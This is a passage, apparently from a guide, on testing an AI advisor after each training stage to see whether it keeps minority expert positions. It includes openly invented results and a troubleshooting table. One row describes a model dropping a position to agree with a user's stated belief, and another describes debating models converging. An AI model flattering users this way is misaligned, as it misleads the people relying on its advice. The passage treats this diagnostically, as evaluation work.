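A builder who tests only the finished advisor can't tell which stage caused a low score. The builder should test the base model and then test again after each later stage (SFT, preference training, any merge and adding retrieval), keeping the questions, wordings, sampling settings and judge the same. A reviewer asked Mundada and colleagues to compare models before and after preference training, but they left this to future work, so PluralEval doesn't yet include that comparison.

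Invented results for the hospital show how such a comparison helps.

| Stage | Refusals in 200 default answers | Refusals in 200 answers giving the ethicists' view |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 (22%) | 130 (65%) |
| After SFT on all 20 experts' answers | 58 (29%) | 158 (79%) |
| After preference training | 8 (4%) | 150 (75%) |

SFT brought both figures close to the panel's 30% and 80%. Preference training then nearly eliminated refusal from the default answers. The small drop in the last column could be chance, so the advisor can still give the ethicists' view on request. Recognition training would therefore be unlikely to help. The builder should instead weaken the preference training or give it target proportions.

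Smaller changes take more answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, the builder needs about 290 answers at each stage.

The test should include questions the builder kept out of training, because an advisor may reproduce a dissent it has memorized and drop dissent everywhere else. It should also include questions on which all 20 experts agree, to catch an advisor that has learned to report disagreement where there is none. A test of only contested questions would miss that error.

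The same symptom can have more than one cause, so the builder should make one change at a time and repeat the test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A position vanishes after SFT | The builder trained on majority labels | Train on every expert's own answer |
| Its share falls after preference training | Strong optimisation, or a base model that rarely gave it | Keep the model closer to the base model during training, or set target proportions |
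| Its share is right in testing but too low for users | The live advisor uses a lower temperature | Test with live settings, and put both positions in every answer |
| Users can't get it even on request | One-sided training damaged the model's ability to recognize it | Try recognition training, then retest the default answers |
| The total is right but one field's answers are wrong | Errors in different fields cancel out | Measure each field separately, and name the field in training prompts |
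| It disappears when the user states a belief | The model is agreeing with the user | Draft the answer from the records before the model sees the user's opinion |
| It disappears during a debate between models | The models converge or drop details | Save the blind first answers and report those |
| The verdict survives but a reason is missing | Retrieval missed a record, or the software grouped different reasons together | Search by field, and check the draft against the full list of positions |
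| The answer contains positions that no expert holds | Training rewarded coverage alone, or the model blended opposing views | Measure validity, and write from a fixed list |
| The right positions appear under the wrong names | The model paraphrased without the records' details | Copy names and counts from the records, and have the holders approve the wording |
| A weak position looks as strong as a well supported one | The reward or the format treats every view equally | State the support for each position, and test questions on which the experts agree |
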